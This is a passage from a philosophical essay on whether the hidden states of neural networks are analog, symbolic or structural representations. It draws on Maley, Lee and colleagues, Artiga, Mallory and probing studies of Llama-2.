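They go further, and claim that even a complete list of the assignments does not determine the format. In their Lucky Scrambled Thermometer, someone assigns 100 heights of mercury to 100 temperatures one by one, at random. By sheer luck, every height gets the same temperature that it has in an ordinary thermometer. Maley's definition seems to make this instrument analog, since taller columns do stand for higher temperatures. Lee and colleagues deny that it is, because no rule connects taller with warmer,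 and the instrument has only a list of 100 separate stipulations. They compare two mathematical functions:

*f*(*x*) = *x*²

*g*(*x*) = √[(*x*² + 3)(*x*² − 2) + (6 − *x*²)]

The expression under the root simplifies to *x*⁴, so the two functions always give the same value, but the calculations differ. Mathematicians usually treat them as one function. Lee and colleagues think the calculation matters for representations, and they call a relation "rulebound" if it appears in the rule. "Taller than" is rulebound in an ordinary thermometer but not in the lucky one.

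An advantage of this theory is that it doesn't restrict analog representation to magnitudes. Green is not a greater or lesser hue than red, but a photograph that shows each hue by the same hue seems to be analog. This matters for the colour networks, where the hues lie on a circle and have no highest or lowest member. Maley has a fairly good answer, because he counts distances as magnitudes, and one hue can be nearer to red than another. So for codes that depend on distance, the two theories probably disagree more about whether anything besides the assignments matters than about which relations count.

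The disadvantage is that someone could write a rule for almost any scrambled mapping. Lee and colleagues imagine a Gruesome Thermometer, whose heights correspond to temperatures in an apparently random way. They define a relation to fit those heights, "schwarmer than", which ranks 92 °C above 70 °C but 70 °C above 80 °C. The height relation then corresponds to "schwarmer than", so the instrument counts as fully analog. They offer two replies without choosing between them. Perhaps only natural relations count, which would bring them close to Maley. Or perhaps the Gruesome Thermometer really is analog, and only seems otherwise because humans do not sort temperatures by how schwarm they are. Aliens who did might find it easier to read than our thermometers. This second reply is harder to dismiss for trained networks than for thermometers, because networks may respond to relations that people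 have no word for.

### Mirroring, purity and mass

Lee and colleagues also hold that codes can be more or less analog, in three independent ways.

Mirroring is the extent to which the code preserves its rulebound relations. It equals the size of the largest part of the system in which those relations hold without exception, divided by the size of the whole system. Suppose a population map uses 100 shades of red for 100 population densities, with darker shades for denser populations, but someone has swapped the two darkest. Removing one of the swapped shades and the density it stands for restores the order, so the map's mirroring is 99/100.

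Purity is the extent to which rulebound relations distinguish the vehicles from one another. In the example that Lee and colleagues use, ten letters stand for ten cities, A for Athens, B for Beijing and so on. Each letter comes in three sizes. A big letter means that the city has more than 10 million people, a medium one means between 1 and 10 million, and a small one means fewer than 1 million. The system has 10 × 3 = 30 vehicles. The only rulebound relation is "larger than", and a big A and a big B are larger than exactly the same letters, so they share what Lee and colleagues call a structural profile. There are three such profiles, one for each size. Vehicles that share a structural profile can still differ in what they represent, as big A and big B do, and Lee and colleagues say that these have different nominal profiles. The number of nominal profiles is the number of vehicles divided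 by the number of structural profiles, 30/3 = 10. Then:

purity = structural profiles / (structural profiles + nominal profiles) = 3 / (3 + 10) = 3/13

With ten sizes instead of three, purity would rise to 10/20.

Mass is the number of structural profiles. A heat map with 1,000 colours has more mass than one with ten, though both may have perfect mirroring and purity. The table applies the definitions to several systems.

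| System | Mirroring | Purity | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermometer, 100 heights | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Lucky Scrambled Thermometer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Population map with two shades swapped | 99/100 | 1 | 99 |
| Ten city letters in three sizes | 1 | 3/13 | 3 |
| Ten city letters in ten sizes | 1 | 10/20 | 10 |

Lee and colleagues do not combine the scores into a total, and think there is no fact about how to weigh them. But they allow us to score a system's features separately. When letters are printed in different sizes, the sizes alone form a perfectly analog system and the letters alone form a perfectly symbolic one. A hidden layer could be mixed in the same way, with one direction in its activation space representing a graded quantity while other differences only label individuals.

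### Ten one-hot vectors and ten points on a line

Suppose a layer of ten units represents ten cities. One common code is the one-hot vector, in which a single unit has an activation of 1 and the others are at 0. Athens is (1, 0, 0, …) and Beijing is (0, 1, 0, …). All 45 pairs of patterns are the same distance apart, √(1² + 1²) or about 1.41, so the distances carry no information about which cities are alike. The order of the units is arbitrary too, because a programmer could renumber them, and move their weights to match, without changing what the network does. "Comes earlier in the list" is therefore an invented relation, like the one in the scrambled thermometer.

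If the rule for reading this code uses no relations, all three scores are zero. Even if we count distance as rulebound, the ten vectors share the same structural profile, so the purity is 1/11 and the mass is 1.

Now suppose the same ten units represent ten temperatures, from 1 to 10 degrees, by patterns that lie at equal intervals along a straight line:

**p**(*t*) = **a** + *t***d**

Here **a** is the starting pattern and **d** is the change in the pattern for each extra degree. The distance between the patterns for temperatures *s* and *t* is |*s* − *t*| times the length of **d**, so the patterns for 2 and 9 degrees are seven times as far apart as those for 2 and 3. If the rule is that patterns farther along the line stand for higher temperatures, mirroring and purity are both 1, and the mass is 10. This code is analog and the other is symbolic, even though both use the same units and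 distinguish the same number of things.

One-hot units are only on or off, but they might still be very coarse analog representations. The philosophers Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020) make a similar argument about detectors in general. They imagine a spring scale that moves in steps of one gram, then one that moves in steps of two grams, and so on up to one that moves only when the load reaches 100 kg. Since no single step in the series removes the structure, they conclude that a detector is a limiting case of a structural representation. Maley agrees about the scale, because weight is a magnitude that a better spring would show in finer steps, but he thinks some other detectors are different. He considers two ways to detect groceries at the end of a supermarket conveyor belt. A sensor that measures the distance to the nearest item could control a lamp with two levels of brightness, or ten.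 With a light beam across the belt, an item either breaks the beam or doesn't, so there is nothing to show more finely. The unit for Athens is like the light beam, while a unit that comes on above 20 °C is more like the scale.

### What could count as a rule in a network?

The makers and users of a thermometer can state the rule for reading it. Lee and colleagues are largely neutral about what rules are, and say only that a rule need not be something anyone could put into words. It is therefore unclear what would distinguish an ordinary code inside a network from a scrambled one that happens to work.

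Researchers' own rules for decoding a layer are a poor basis for determining its format, because the format would then change with the researcher. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo, in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, raise a more basic objection. They argue that explaining formats by appeal to interpreters and conventions would be circular, because cognitive scientists want formats to help explain how a system can interpret things and follow conventions at all.

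Training does not distinguish smooth codes from lookup tables, even though it replaces the random assignment that made the lucky thermometer lucky. It adjusts all the weights a little at a time in both cases, and nothing in it corresponds to the difference between stating a rule and making a list.

The weights that lead out of the layer are more promising. Suppose the network in the example of ten temperatures on a line has to output the temperature as a number. It could use one output unit, with weights **w** chosen so that **w** · **a** = 0 and **w** · **d** = 1. Then **w** · **p**(*t*) = *t* for all ten temperatures. The same weights also give 4.5 for a pattern halfway between those for 4 and 5 degrees, even if that pattern never occurred in training.

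Alternatively, the next layer could contain ten detectors, each of which responds only to patterns very close to one of the ten points. The first detector would connect to the output with a weight of 1, the second with a weight of 2, and so on. This network gives the same answers as the other on the ten training temperatures, but at 4.5 degrees no detector responds, so the output is zero. Changing the fourth detector's weight to 40 would change the answer for 4 degrees to 40 and leave the other nine answers the same. This network is a lucky scramble because its patterns lie along a line in the right order, but the later layers process them as ten unrelated tokens.

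So we can define the distinction between a rule and a list precisely in a network, and test it with intermediate patterns and small changes to weights. This goes beyond Lee and colleagues, whose rules map vehicles to contents, because outgoing weights only map activations to further activations. But it fits an idea that Maley credits to Matthew Katz, that the format of representations depends on how a user reads them, and that the user need not be a person and can be part of the system.

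The two networks also show the practical differences that Lee and colleagues expect between analog and symbolic systems. An analog code is easy to learn because one simple rule assigns many contents at once. A symbolic code assigns each content separately, which makes it harder to learn but easier to alter, and it can represent things that have no order.

### The digital-hardware objection

So far, "activation" has meant a number. In a physical machine something has to hold the number, and most computers hold it as a string of bits, each of which is a circuit element at a high or a low voltage. In a common 16-bit format, 0.73 and 0.74 become:

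| Activation | Stored pattern | Number of ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0011100111010111 | 10 |
| 0.74 | 0011100111101100 | 9 |

If a high voltage represents a one, the smaller activation has more high voltages than the larger. Similarly, the patterns for "73" and "74" on a digital display differ, but neither pattern is greater than the other.

This seems to mean that such a network can't be analog in Maley's sense. His 2020 definition requires that a "physical quantity" of some property specify the quantity represented. The 2026 definition omits the word "physical", but the discussion leading up to it still refers to a physical magnitude. However, Maley doesn't seem to rule out digital networks. He mentions large language models among the systems we do not fully understand, in which researchers have to investigate candidate representations case by case.

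One reply is that 0.74 is itself a magnitude, decoded from the sixteen voltages. Lewis excluded such quantities by requiring magnitudes that are primitive, or nearly so, in physics. Maley dropped that requirement, so he can't use it to reject the reply. But the reply would also make every digital thermometer analog, because the digits "74" decode to a larger number than the digits "73".

A better reply starts from Maley's own observation that formats can be nested. In the binary numeral 0111, which stands for seven, each digit alone is an analog representation, because the higher voltage stands for the larger digit, but the numeral as a whole is digital. Defending the map view of networks on digital chips requires the reverse, an analog whole whose parts are numerals. Intuition offers less support for this kind of nesting. A gazetteer that lists the latitude and longitude of every town contains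 the information needed to draw a map, but most people would not call it a map.

The theory of Lee and colleagues doesn't firmly settle whether the code is analog either. Bit strings can be listed in dictionary order, which matches numerical order for positive numbers in the 16-bit format. A rule that later strings stand for higher temperatures would map a relation among the vehicles to a relation among the contents, as the theory requires. Whether the code is analog then depends on whether dictionary order is natural enough to count, which Lee and colleagues left open when they discussed the Gruesome Thermometer.

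### Structural and functional resemblance

The objection is more serious for O'Brien and Opie, who base the meaning of a network's states on structural resemblance, which they define as resemblance that rests on physical relations among the vehicles. They write that in any implementation of Cottrell's face network, the physical relations among its activation patterns capture relations among faces. This may be true in neurons, where a larger activation could be a higher firing rate, but it is hard to see how it could be true of a digital chip. Their evidence about weights also came from simulated networks.

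O'Brien and Opie recognise another kind of second-order resemblance, which they call functional, in which the pattern of causes and effects among the vehicles mirrors relations among the things represented. Their example in *Functional resemblance and the internalization of rules* (2001) is a Turing machine that adds whole numbers. When its tape holds tokens for 3 and 4, the machine eventually writes a token for 7. The tokens are nothing like numbers, but the way some tokens lead to others matches the way numbers add up. Similarly, when astronomers simulate the planets on a digital computer, the computer's states lead to one another in a pattern that mirrors the planets' motions.

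A network simulated on a digital computer fits this description well. But O'Brien and Opie reject functional resemblance as the basis of meaning in networks because they consider causal relations extrinsic to the vehicles. They want to explain meaning by the vehicles' intrinsic properties. By that standard, the simulated colour networks did not structurally resemble colours.

They can reply that they treat artificial networks as idealised models of networks in the brain. An engineer can simulate a bridge to find out how the real one would bend, although nothing in the computer bends. This defence is reasonable for a theory of the brain, but it doesn't extend to a language model, which doesn't represent any physical network that could have the structural resemblance instead.

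Perhaps, then, causal relations should count. *Analog Simulation*, by Trenholme, analyses analog simulation as a near isomorphism between the causal structure of the simulation and that of the process it simulates. For Trenholme, then, the causal correspondence that O'Brien and Opie find in Turing machines is the mark of an analog simulation. Maley's criticism of a similar idea that Facchin describes is a reason for caution. A shop's sales program stores the number of items in stock and subtracts each sale. Its states and operations correspond to the stock and the sales, but almost any program that represents something corresponds to it in this way. If such correspondence made a system structural, there would be few non-structural systems left to contrast with it.

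Never counting causal relations is a problem too, because it would exclude one of the best examples of a map in the brain. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at a particular place. Maley includes them among his structural representations, and says that their spatial structure preserves that of the environment. But Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo point out that place cells are not laid out in the hippocampus as the places are laid out in the room. Cells for neighbouring places are instead related causally, in that activity in one tends to produce activity in the other, and this relation comes in degrees. If we count it, we can't reject the relations in a digital simulation merely for being causal.

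### Format as computational role

Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo think philosophers have relied too much on intuitions about words, pictures and maps. In their account, a format is a computational profile, the set of constraints on how the vehicles can vary. They compare vehicles to action figures. Some figures have arms that swing freely, others have arms that click into a few positions, and in cheap ones moving one leg may also move the other. Inner constraints limit the positions a part can take, and outer constraints limit how parts can move relative to each other.

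The account clearly distinguishes the two codes for ten things. In the one-hot code, each unit has two possible values, and exactly one unit must be on. In the code along a line, each unit can take many values, but the value of any unit that varies determines the values of the other nine. Neither description involves voltages. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo hold that computational vehicles are independent of their medium, so neurons, beads on an abacus and electronic circuits can all have the same profile.

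It is less clear which vehicles we should describe, but activations seem to be the right ones if we want to explain why the network calls a card orange. The network adds, multiplies and compares whole activations, and none of these operations depends on any individual bit as such, although the circuits that multiply two activations do respond to individual bits. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo also say that the vehicles in an electronic computer are ultimately voltage ranges that stand for 0 and 1, because later circuits respond only to which range a voltage falls in. On that description, every network on a digital chip has two-valued vehicles, just as a word processor does. But they allow for describing activations instead when they say that how finely we distinguish formats should depend on what we want to explain.

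Their account removes the hardware objection, but it doesn't imply that networks are analog. They expect there to be many formats that have no counterpart among public representations. They consider even the place-cell system misleading to call map-like, partly because its cells influence one another only with certain probabilities. The profile of a hidden layer might combine some map-like features with others we have no name for.

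### The same network on an analog chip

Engineers also build chips that do most of a network's arithmetic without bits. A common design has a grid of wires with an adjustable resistor at each crossing. The voltage on each row stands for an activation, and the conductance of each resistor (how easily it lets current through) stands for a weight. By Ohm's law, the current through a resistor is the voltage multiplied by the conductance. The currents flowing into a column add together, so their total is the weighted sum of a unit's inputs.

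Conductance can't be negative, so a designer can use two resistors for each weight and subtract one current from the other. For example, if the activations are 0.8 and 0.5 and the weights are 0.5 and −0.2, the pairs of conductances might be 0.5 and 0 for the first weight, and 0.1 and 0.3 for the second. One column carries 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45, the other carries 0 + 0.15 = 0.15, and the difference is 0.30, the correct weighted sum.

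On such a chip, an activation of 0.74 is a higher voltage than one of 0.73, so Maley's definition applies to the activations as it did to the voltages in twentieth-century analog computers. Many of these chips convert the column currents to bits before sending them to the next layer, so by that definition the format can switch between analog and digital several times while a network processes one image.

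David Marr's framework for cognitive science treats a system's representations and their physical implementation as separate levels. Maley (2021), in *The Physicality of Representation*, argues that in analog computation they are a single level. If so, moving a trained network from a digital chip to an analog one changes how it represents colours, even if it still gives every card the same name.

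The physical format affects how much an error changes an activation. A one percent disturbance to a voltage that stands for 0.74 changes the activation by less than 0.01. Flipping the second bit of the 16-bit pattern for 0.74 from 0 to 1 changes the activation to 48,512. Knowing the format helps predict such errors, but it does not explain why the network puts orange near red, which it does on both chips.

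The distance between two towns on a printed map is a single physical length that we can measure with a ruler. Activation space has no such length, even on an analog chip. In a layer of a thousand units, the distance between the patterns for red and orange is the square root of the sum of a thousand squared differences in voltage, and the two patterns never occur at the same moment. Lewis would hardly have called that a primitive magnitude. Each activation on an analog chip is a physical amount, but the relation that is supposed to mirror the colours is mathematical on analog and digital chips alike. It therefore seems best to use "analog", in Maley's physical sense, to describe the hardware, and to assess the claim that a network contains a map by treating its activations as numbers, which a digital computer can arrange along a line as well as any other machine.

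## When does a structural resemblance count as a representation?

Once we treat activations as numbers, maps in a network are easy to find, perhaps too easy. Suppose the distances between a network's hidden activation patterns match the similarities among colours. The network may use those distances in its computation, or the match may have nothing to do with its success. Philosophers of mind have argued for decades about what distinguishes the two cases.

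### Newman's problem

The mathematician Max Newman identified the underlying difficulty in 1928, in a reply to Bertrand Russell. Russell had held that we can learn the structure of the physical world from science, but not the intrinsic qualities of the things in it. Newman answered that we would then learn almost nothing except how many things there are, because any collection of the right size has every structure we might look for.

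The proof generalises the example of the scrambled thermometer. Take a set *A* whose members stand in a relation *R*, and any set *B* with the same number of members. Pair them off in any way at all, and let *f*(*x*) be the partner of *x*. Then define a relation *S* on *B*:

*f*(*x*) *S* *f*(*y*) if and only if *x* *R* *y*

Four cities ranked by population can be paired one-to-one with four activation patterns in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. In each pairing, some relation among the patterns exactly mirrors the order of the populations. That relation may have no name and interest no one, but it is enough to make the two sets match perfectly. The bare fact that a network's states share a structure with the cities therefore explains nothing about the network.

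Maley's restriction to magnitudes removes most of these matches. Suppose we compare only the distances between points, and require only that they rank in the same order. Any three points still match any other three if no two distances are equal, because we can pair the corners of the two triangles so that their longest sides correspond and their shortest sides correspond. Four points have six distances, which can be ranked in 720 orders, but there are only 24 ways to pair the points with another four. If all the orders are equally likely, the chance of a match is 1 in 30. For five points it is about 1 in 30,000, so a close match over hundreds of colour samples is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

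Even a resemblance that isn't accidental may not be a representation. Ten patterns along a line match ten temperatures, ten ages and ten prices equally well. A richer match may also have nothing to do with how a system works. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, points out that a map of the New York subway might share its pattern of connections with some group of neurons in your brain, but the map surely doesn't represent those neurons.

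### Exploiting a resemblance

On the usual view, a structural resemblance counts as a representation when the system exploits it. In William Ramsey's example, a toy car has an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car rolls forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels, so the car follows an S-shaped road. The car stays on the road because the groove and the road have the same shape, and nobody has to interpret the groove. With a straight groove, the car would leave the road at the first bend. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, call this kind of similarity a "fuel of success". They explain the phrase with an interventionist account of causation, on which one thing is causally relevant to another if changing the first would change the second.

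Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, splits exploitation into causal sensitivity and success relevance.

Causal sensitivity requires later processing to respond to the relation among the vehicles. In an example Williams takes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, neurons differ slightly in hue, and their order by hue happens to mirror something in the environment. No process in the brain responds to differences in hue, so the order has no effect. To show causal sensitivity, an experimenter has to change the relation and find that later processing changes as a result. Changing a single vehicle gives weaker evidence. As Williams observes, Meng and colleagues traced the effects of changing particular activations in a language model, but they did not test whether anything in the model responds to relations between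 activations. A positive result for one relation also doesn't establish sensitivity to others. Later layers might respond to the offset between two points (the direction and distance from one to the other) but not to distance in general.

Success relevance requires that performance depend on how well the structure matches its target. Williams imagines that distances in the activation space of a frog's brain happen to match the distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. The brain may well be sensitive to its own distances, so the match could pass the first test. But the frog would catch just as many flies if the asteroids moved. To show success relevance, an experimenter has to make the match better or worse and find that performance improves or declines with it.

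A structural resemblance counts as a representation only if there is a standard of success. A frog that snaps at a small black object and gets no food has done what it was disposed to do, yet it has failed. Shea explains why this is a failure by appealing to the disposition's history: frogs kept it because such objects were usually flies. For a trained network, the relevant history is its training. If a model was trained only on text, that history leaves open whether its task concerns the world or only words.

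Both tests can be applied to the invented network that represents ten temperatures by points along a line. In one version, a single output unit computes the temperature from the position on the line. Swapping the patterns for 4 and 7 degrees makes the output 7 at 4 degrees and 4 at 7 degrees. Retraining the output weights can't repair this, because a weighted sum changes at a constant rate along a line and so can't fit all ten points in their new order. In the other version, ten detectors each respond to one pattern. After the same swap, exchanging two outgoing weights corrects every answer. An experimenter should therefore let the later weights readjust before measuring the damage. Any damage that remains is good evidence that the answers depended on the arrangement, since the patterns are as easy to tell apart as before.

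### Are structural representations just detectors?

Ramsey used the story of the toy car to distinguish internal models from "receptors", states that merely respond to something. In his 2007 book, he argued that receptors are not representations at all. The infrared sensor in an automatic tap turns the water on, just as a handle does, and saying that it represents hands explains nothing more. Ramsey thought that the older symbol-processing theories had posited genuine internal models, while neural network theories posited mostly receptors.

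Some philosophers replied that the hidden layers of networks contain models too, since their clusters mirror categories in the domain. Morgan agrees, but his more radical objection is that receptors and structural representations are the same thing. He compares the best account of each. The psychologist Randy Gallistel holds that a system of states represents a target when it is homomorphic to the target, causal links maintain the match, and the match guides behaviour. The philosopher Fred Dretske holds that a state represents what it detects when evolution or learning has given it control over behaviour because it detects that thing. Morgan argues that wherever a state reliably varies with something, there is a homomorphism between them, even if each has only two values. A car's oil light has fewer states than its fuel gauge, but both are measuring instruments.

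Morgan's best cases are biological clocks. A plant's circadian clock is synchronized with day and night and times the plant's activities, so it satisfies both accounts. The Somalian cavefish, which has evolved in darkness for millions of years, has a 47-hour clock that regulates its metabolism but tracks nothing outside the fish, so it satisfies neither account. If Morgan is right, exploited resemblance is real but very common, and not distinctively mental.

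Nirshberg and Shapiro reach a similar conclusion using a series of increasingly coarse spring scales. They also deny that structure determines what a state represents any better than detection does, because one structure is homomorphic to many things. Maley accepts the second point. A thermometer represents temperature because of how people designed and use it, and the homomorphism alone only makes it a candidate for representing temperature.

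Gładziejewski and Miłkowski insist that structural representations and detectors differ. Artiga's *Understanding Structural Representations* argues that the two sides have been talking past each other because they mean different things by "exploit". For example, a cell in a cricket's ear might be on when a bat's ultrasound is present and off otherwise, firing 50 times faster when on. We can call this a homomorphism between two firing rates and two conditions. If a drug changed the ratio from 50 to 100 but left "on" and "off" tied to the presence and absence of ultrasound, the cricket would escape from bats just as often. Its success therefore depends on each state separately and not on the relation between them.

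Artiga sets out five definitions, each stricter than the last:

| What the system must do, in addition to the rows above | Simplest example |
|---|---|
| Use each vehicle successfully, thanks to the match | The cricket's on-off cell |
| Use relations among vehicles to deal with relations among things | A bee's learned link between yellow and nectar |
| Contain a component that responds to the relation | Cells that detect when neurons for "round" and "yellow" fire together, a sign that one object is both |
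| Perform various mathematical operations on the vehicles | An insect's comparison of a stored view of a feeding site with its present view |
| Do this offline, without current input driving it | A rat's rehearsal of a route before running it |

Morgan's argument succeeds against the loosest definition. The cricket doesn't meet the next, stricter definition, but the bee does. If a child paints the garden flowers pink, the bees there learn to link pink with nectar, and they forage badly once the paint has gone because that link no longer matches a lasting connection in the world.

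Artiga also applies the cricket argument to graded detectors, such as a photoreceptor that fires at different rates in different light. We could explain how it works by listing the firing rates, the light intensity that goes with each, and the effect of each on later cells, without mentioning the order of the rates. This kind of explanation works well for the network with ten detectors. For the network with one output unit, it leaves out the order of the patterns, which explains why a single set of weights gives all ten answers and why a pattern halfway between two trained ones gives a sensible answer.

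Churchland and others have argued that trained networks are homomorphic to their domains and that the homomorphism is useful. According to Artiga, defenders of this map view still have to show that a network does worse when someone weakens the match between relations but leaves each state's own correspondence in place. Artiga allows that researchers may be able to show this, and some intervention experiments on recent networks come close to testing it.

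### Does the notion explain anything?

Artiga's deeper doubt is whether exploiting a structure is what makes something a clear case of representation. A cell in a cricket's ear qualifies under the loose definitions, but few people consider it a clear case. The strict definitions add requirements, and these may be what makes the remaining cases clear, rather than the exploited structure. For example, a rat that rehearses a route before running it is dealing with places where it is not, which is a good reason to speak of representation whatever the format. The added features also don't always occur together. A circadian clock can run for days without daylight, which is a kind of offline use, though it may be only a simple detector of time. Artiga suspects that "structural representation" refers to a mixture of features and not a natural kind.

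This is a fair criticism of anyone who, like O'Brien and Opie, treats resemblance as the source of meaning. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a network succeeds because of a resemblance. Artiga grants that structural correspondences can help to explain success, and questions only whether this makes a state a representation. If scrambling a hidden layer ruins a network's performance even after the later weights have readjusted, the layer's arrangement explains the performance, whether or not we call it a representation.

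Facchin objects that the name "structural representation" covers several different things. In 2021 he argued, much as Morgan did, that structural representations are no better than detectors. By 2024, Maley reports, he had disowned that argument because it treated different kinds of structural representation as one. He now distinguishes four kinds. A structural map is a single vehicle that is structurally similar to its target. A structural space is a graded family of states, like the heights of the liquid in a thermometer, whose order matches the order of what they stand for. In a structural simulation, the steps of a computation correspond to the steps of a process. In structural dynamics, the vehicles change over time as their targets do.

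Maley considers maps and spaces to be varieties of one kind, but they require different experiments. The 61 weights leading into one hidden unit of a colour network could form a map, because they exist together and their profile may resemble a spectrum. The hidden patterns could form a space, because the network produces them one at a time. An experimenter would test the map by changing the proportions among the weights, and the space by changing the positions of the patterns relative to one another. Success in one test is only weak evidence of success in the other. Townsend's results for the colour networks suggest this, since they were much better for the patterns than for the weights.

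### Content that nothing uses yet

Robert Cummins and his colleagues have objected to tying representation to use. In *Representation and Unexploited Content* (2006), they argued that a representation can have content that the system cannot yet exploit, and that learning often means coming to exploit it. For example, a traveller who uses a map only to count the stations on a route may later discover that it already showed the distances between them.

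In the temperature network with ten detectors, for example, the patterns lie along a line in order of temperature, but the later layers ignore that order. Suppose an engineer removes the detectors, attaches a single output unit, and trains it only on 2 and 9 degrees. Any weights that give the right answer for two points on the line also give it for the other eight, so the new unit learns ten temperatures from two examples. It could not do this if the patterns were scrambled. Their order explains why two examples are enough, although nothing in the network had used that order before.

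Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, ask whether an internal state carries information, whether the information is useful for the system's goals, whether its format makes it usable, and whether the system actually uses it. The signals that leave the retina carry useful information about which object is in view, but extracting it takes much more processing. A rat's brain may encode the texture of a maze's walls in an easily usable format, though the texture does not help the rat find food. A state can also carry useful, usable information without affecting behaviour. Baker and colleagues do not say which of these states count as representations, because they think the answer depends on the purpose of the research.

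In Mamak and Miłkowski's account (*Meaning from matching*, 2025), a representational mechanism must respond to whether its information is accurate, for example by checking one source against another. They contrast this with more liberal theories, which allow "junk representations" whose content the system could never exploit.

If we drop use, as Cummins does, Newman's problem returns, and we need some other reason to say that the points on the line represent temperatures and not ages or prices. Causes can supply one, as they did for the colour networks, but then resemblance no longer fixes the content by itself. It seems better to say that the first network had an exploitable resemblance and that the new output unit exploited it. An unexploited resemblance can help explain what a network will learn easily, but not what it already does.

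### Must something compare the vehicles?

The network with one output unit uses the order of its patterns, but it never compares two of them. It receives one pattern at a time, and the output weights turn that pattern into a number. Mallory and Maley disagree about whether this is enough for structural representation.

Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, says that an analog layout of vehicles becomes structural representation only when some operation acts on the relations between the vehicles. The layout may be useful even without such an operation, for instance because a small disturbance to a vehicle produces only a small error in what it represents.

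Shea defends much the same distinction in *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, using the example of honeybees. A returning bee waggles more for more distant nectar, so similar dances stand for similar distances. But no bee compares two dances, and the relation between dances doesn't affect where the other bees fly. Shea calls such a system "organized" and reserves "structural representation" for cases like a map, where the distance between two dots represents a distance. Organization is still valuable. If one neuron's firing rate stands for the number of objects in one group, and another's for the number in a second group, a third neuron can represent the total by adding the two rates, without any neuron having to respond to the difference between them.

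Maley's reply to Lee and colleagues, that a representation's format does not depend on how it is later processed, also applies here. A simple anemometer represents wind speed by how fast its head rotates, and does little more than keep a running average. The Norden bombsight represented wind speed by the angle of a dial, and used it in a calculation involving several thousand moving parts. The rotation speed and the dial angle are both analog representations of wind speed, despite this difference in processing. Mallory has conceded to Maley that the mapping need only be a homomorphism, not one-to-one, but still distinguishes analog from structural representation.

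Much of this disagreement is about words, because both sides can accept that the one-output network's code is analog, that its success depends on the order of the code, and that nothing in the network represents the relation between two temperatures. Mallory's distinction is still useful for experiments, because evidence that a network reads positions correctly doesn't show that it can work out that one thing is hotter than another, or nearer to it.

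Mallory's example of an operation on relations is attention, the mechanism that moves information between words in most current language models. The model has a vector for each word, or piece of a word, in its input. An attention head multiplies one vector, **x**, by a learned matrix *W*_Q, and another vector, **y**, by a learned matrix *W*_K. It then takes the dot product of the results:

score(**x**, **y**) = (*W*_Q **x**) · (*W*_K **y**)

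The higher the score, the more information passes from the position of **y** to the position of **x**. If the matrices left the vectors unchanged and all the vectors had the same length, a smaller distance between two vectors would always give a higher score. Attention would then be sensitive to distance, the relation that is supposed to mirror similarity.

But training determines the attention head's matrices, and they can discard the directions along which, say, colours are arranged. The score for **x** and **y** can also differ from the score for **y** and **x**, whereas distance is the same both ways. So an attention head responds to some relation between vectors, as Mallory says, but an experimenter still has to show that this relation is the one that mirrors the domain. Attention also compares only vectors in the same input. If red is the only colour in the input, no head compares it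 with orange, however close together the model places them. Williams thinks attention probably helps compute offsets between vectors, but suggests that the layers after it may do the subtraction.

Mallory contrasts attention with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and compress what they have read into a single hidden state. He says recurrent networks have no operation for computing relations between the vectors for different items. This is true of the basic design, which contains only weighted sums and a fixed function, but training can build a comparison out of those parts. Suppose the hidden state holds 3 and the new input is 8. One unit subtracts the stored number from the new one and gets 5. Another does the reverse and gets −5, which the function described earlier turns into zero. The two outputs add up to 5, the distance between the numbers, and the same weights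 work for any other pair.

Many recurrent networks also have gates that multiply activations together, and engineers used attention in recurrent translation systems before they built models that relied on it alone. Attention adds a built-in comparison that can reach any earlier word directly. Without attention, a recurrent network has to learn the comparison and also preserve the earlier item in a state of fixed size. This is a good reason to expect structural representation, in Mallory's sense, to be more common in networks with attention, but it doesn't show that recurrent networks lack it.

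## Do the internal states of trained networks mirror their domains?

Researchers have to find a resemblance before they can test whether a network exploits it. The colour networks had at most 25 hidden units and a single task. A large language model has thousands of units in each layer and learns from text about almost everything, so researchers usually have to guess which domain a layer might mirror and then look for the resemblance.

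Researchers use two main methods to test whether a network's internal states mirror its domain. One is to train a probe, a simple formula that estimates a property of the input, such as a city's latitude, from the activations. The other is representational similarity analysis, which compares distances, as Townsend did for the colour networks. Either method can indicate a resemblance that doesn't exist or fail to detect a real one.

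### Probing for places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models from the company Meta. They worked in four steps:

1. They gave the model the name of a place, such as "Los Angeles" or "Caspian Sea", and recorded the activations of one layer at the end of the name. They did this for almost 40,000 places.
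2. They set some of the places aside as a test set.
3. For the remaining places, they calculated the weights that best turned the activations into the known latitude, and another set of weights for the longitude.
4. They applied the same weights to the test places and compared the predicted positions with the real ones.

The language model itself doesn't change during this procedure. If **a**ᵢ is the list of activations for place *i*, and *y*ᵢ is its latitude, step 3 chooses the weights **w** that minimise

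Σ(*y*ᵢ − **w** · **a**ᵢ)² + *λ*|**w**|²

The first part is the total squared error, and the second is a penalty on large weights, scaled by *λ*. The penalty makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual places. Memorising is a risk because a probe of the largest Llama-2 model has 8,192 weights.

The usual score for a probe is *R*², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The table gives the results for the largest model, which has 70 billion weights.

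| What the probe predicts | *R*² | Error, normal test | Error, whole block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Places in the United States | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Places in New York City | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Death years of historical figures | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

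Gurnee and Tegmark also tried a small neural network as the probe, but it hardly outperformed the weighted sum. So latitude, longitude and date can each be read off along a roughly straight direction in activation space.

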